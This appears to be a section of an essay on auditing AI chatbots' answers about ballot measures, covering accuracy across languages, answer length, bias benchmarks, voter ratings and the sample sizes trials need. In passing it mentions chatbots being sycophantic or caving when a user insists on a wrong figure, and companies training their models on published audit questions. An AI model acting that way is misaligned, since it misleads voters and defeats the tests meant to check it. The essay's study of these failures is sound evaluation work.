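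Language affects ordinary explanations too. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on questions about voting procedures in ten US states and found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%. The Spanish answers more often got the main point right but left out an exception or a required step. A Spanish speaker who asks how a measure would affect them could similarly be told about the tax but not the rent assistance.

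### Why neither a questionnaire nor a forced vote is enough

A general questionnaire can't certify an assistant's answers about ballot measures. On Barmettler's evidence, it doesn't reliably predict a model's position on a concrete proposal. It also doesn't describe a household, so a model could score exactly in the centre and still give the renter the wrong baseline or leave out her tax refund.

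The format of the answers can affect an audit's results as much as the questions do. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots on news from the same day. The best got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right but scored 11 to 13% lower when they had to answer in their own words, as they would for a voter.

Length limits can have a larger effect. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a replication in which GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. Also dropping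 questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, lowered the share to 15.8%.

The replication is the better guide to normal use. But a voter who asks for a one-sentence answer imposes much the same limit as the Post did, so a ballot audit should test both short and long answers.

A forced vote is closer to the subject because it uses real measures, but it isn't an explanation either. Barmettler told the models not to elaborate, so the study can't show which effects they would have mentioned to a voter. Grok might vote "no" 94% of the time and still explain each measure fairly, while a model that voted "yes" on exactly half could leave out the same kind of benefit every time. Refusing to vote may be the right behaviour for an assistant that is supposed to withhold its opinions, as long as it still explains the measure.

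Auditors can get closer to normal use by starting from what people actually type. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) combined 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues and three ways of framing each issue. The researchers used 636,000 of the resulting prompts, which numbered about 2.49 million, to test ten models.

When the request favoured no side, every model took a consistent stance (positive, negative or neutral) on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive or negative on 111 of the 212 issues. The ten models also resembled one another closely, so a voter who compares two chatbots may not be getting a second opinion. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues with polling data, which came from a website whose users choose to take part.

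These results come from older models writing blogs and essays, so they don't carry over directly to current assistants. An auditor can still use the method by collecting the ways voters ask about a measure and combining them with a list of households. The grading would need to change, because Röttger and colleagues used a model to judge whether each text was for or against the issue, and that kind of grader would pass a neutral-sounding answer with the wrong tax figure.

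### Ratings by people and whole conversations

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Respondents saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

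Barmettler suggests that users who see models as left-leaning may be misjudging how the models respond to concrete proposals. Both findings could be right, since a model can describe an issue in language that sounds progressive and still vote "no" on a progressive measure. For a voter who wants an explanation, the language matters more than the model's vote.

People can judge tone better than completeness. An auditor could help a measure's supporters and opponents judge completeness by showing them the published list of effects next to the answer and asking whether the answer left out anything important. The auditor should keep the two groups' ratings separate, because an average could hide an answer that one side rates highly and the other rates poorly.

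Most of these tests stop after one reply. CivicEval, the evaluation system behind the CivicChats website, covers whole conversations about ballot measures. *CivicChats* describes how a separate model scores each conversation against a checklist. The checklist depends on the kind of conversation the user chose. CivicEval also checks for sycophancy, according to UChicago News. A good score shows that a chatbot behaved as its developers intended, but not that voters understood the measure any better. An auditor could test the same way whether an assistant still gives the $100 figure after the renter has insisted three times that the tax will cost her $300.

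### How many voters a trial needs

Only a randomised trial can measure the effect on votes directly. One group reads the assistant's answer and another reads a fuller reference account, and the difference in support is the steering defined earlier. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares voting "yes" in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a near-even vote in which the answer moves support from 49% to 51%:

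- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.4998
- (0.51 − 0.49)² = 0.0004
- n = 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

The trial therefore needs about 19,600 people in total. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Change in the "yes" vote | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
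| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

For comparison, Ash and colleagues had 913 voters across three propositions, which is why BallotBot's intervals were more than 20 points wide.

Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. To show that an answer moves votes by less than 2 points in either direction, an auditor would need about 10,700 people per group, even if the true effect were zero.

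With these numbers, an auditor can't run a separate trial for every local measure. For 300 measures, the auditor would need about 5.9 million participants, and about 15 measures would produce a false alarm even if no answer steered anyone. Many towns don't have 19,600 voters. The auditor could recruit people from elsewhere, but those people wouldn't pay the tax or live near the shelter.

Asking people how they would vote both before and after they read the answer reduces the number of people a trial needs. If the two responses have a correlation of 0.8, the auditor needs only about 36% as many, or roughly 3,500 per group. But people who have just stated a position may stick to it, which would make the answer look less influential than it is.

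An auditor could also test one of the assistant's habits across many measures. Suppose the auditor suspects that leaving out uncertain effects steers voters. Before the trial, the auditor would record which way the omission should push votes on each measure, such as towards "no" on the county sales tax and "yes" on Amendment 87. The trial would then measure movement in the predicted direction, so opposite effects would not cancel out. With 19,600 participants and 300 measures, each measure needs only about 65 people. The result would show whether the habit affects votes on average, but it couldn't rule out that the answer about a particular measure steers voters.

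Every local measure would still get the automated tests. With ten households, two political cues, two languages and five repeats, an audit of 300 measures would involve 60,000 answers. A computer could manage that, but someone would first have to write 300 lists of effects.

### Who should run the audit

Election officials could supply the ballot measure's text, the official analysis and the voting rules, but are not ideal judges of the answers because some, like California's Attorney General, are elected politicians who may have a stake in the vote's outcome. AI companies can see real conversations and fix faults quickly, but they choose what to measure.

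Outside groups are more independent, though their results can be hard to reconcile. States United found no factual errors in its early 2026 round. A few months later, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI, which builds evaluations, had found at least one error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI also judged 90% of the answers to have failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The two groups tested different products with different questions, and readers can compare such results only if auditors publish their questions and scoring rules.

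If an auditor published all the test questions before an election, a company could train its model on them. The auditor could instead publish the method and some sample questions in advance, then release the rest after the vote. A panel that includes both campaigns could approve the list of effects, and a university or nonprofit with no position on the measure could run the tests.

Access is the other problem. Monique Verdier, deputy head of the Dutch authority, said in The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) that the chatbots' operation is "unclear and difficult to verify". De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through programming interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the public apps. They also tested without saved history, though many users have months of it. To audit tailoring, researchers need the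 public app and test accounts with realistic memories, such as a recent complaint about taxes.

Outsiders also can't see what voters ask. A company could run the auditor's grader on real conversations about ballot measures and report only the totals, so no outsider reads private messages. The auditor would have to supervise the run or trust the company to do it properly. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* argues that repeated outside studies can reveal policies that companies haven't disclosed, and cites an index showing that AI companies have become less transparent.

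### When the model changes before election day

An audit applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. If a company changes its model five days before an election, nobody has time to run a new trial on voters. Companies could freeze their models for the last few weeks of a campaign, but that would also stop them from fixing a wrong tax rate or a security flaw.

A better rule would let companies make changes but require them to repeat the automated tests before each release. If the old version leaves out an important effect in 5% of answers and the new one does so in 10%, about 430 answers from each version are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. A company could run this comparison within hours and go back to the old version if the new one did worse. It could correct facts, for example after a new court ruling on a measure, by updating the source documents without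 changing the model.

Auditing an answer requires a record of the model version, the instructions and the documents behind it. Without that record, a voter who saves a bad answer can't show which version produced it, and the auditor can't reproduce it. With these records, a company that discovers a serious mistake could also notify the people who received it, although some may already have mailed their ballots.
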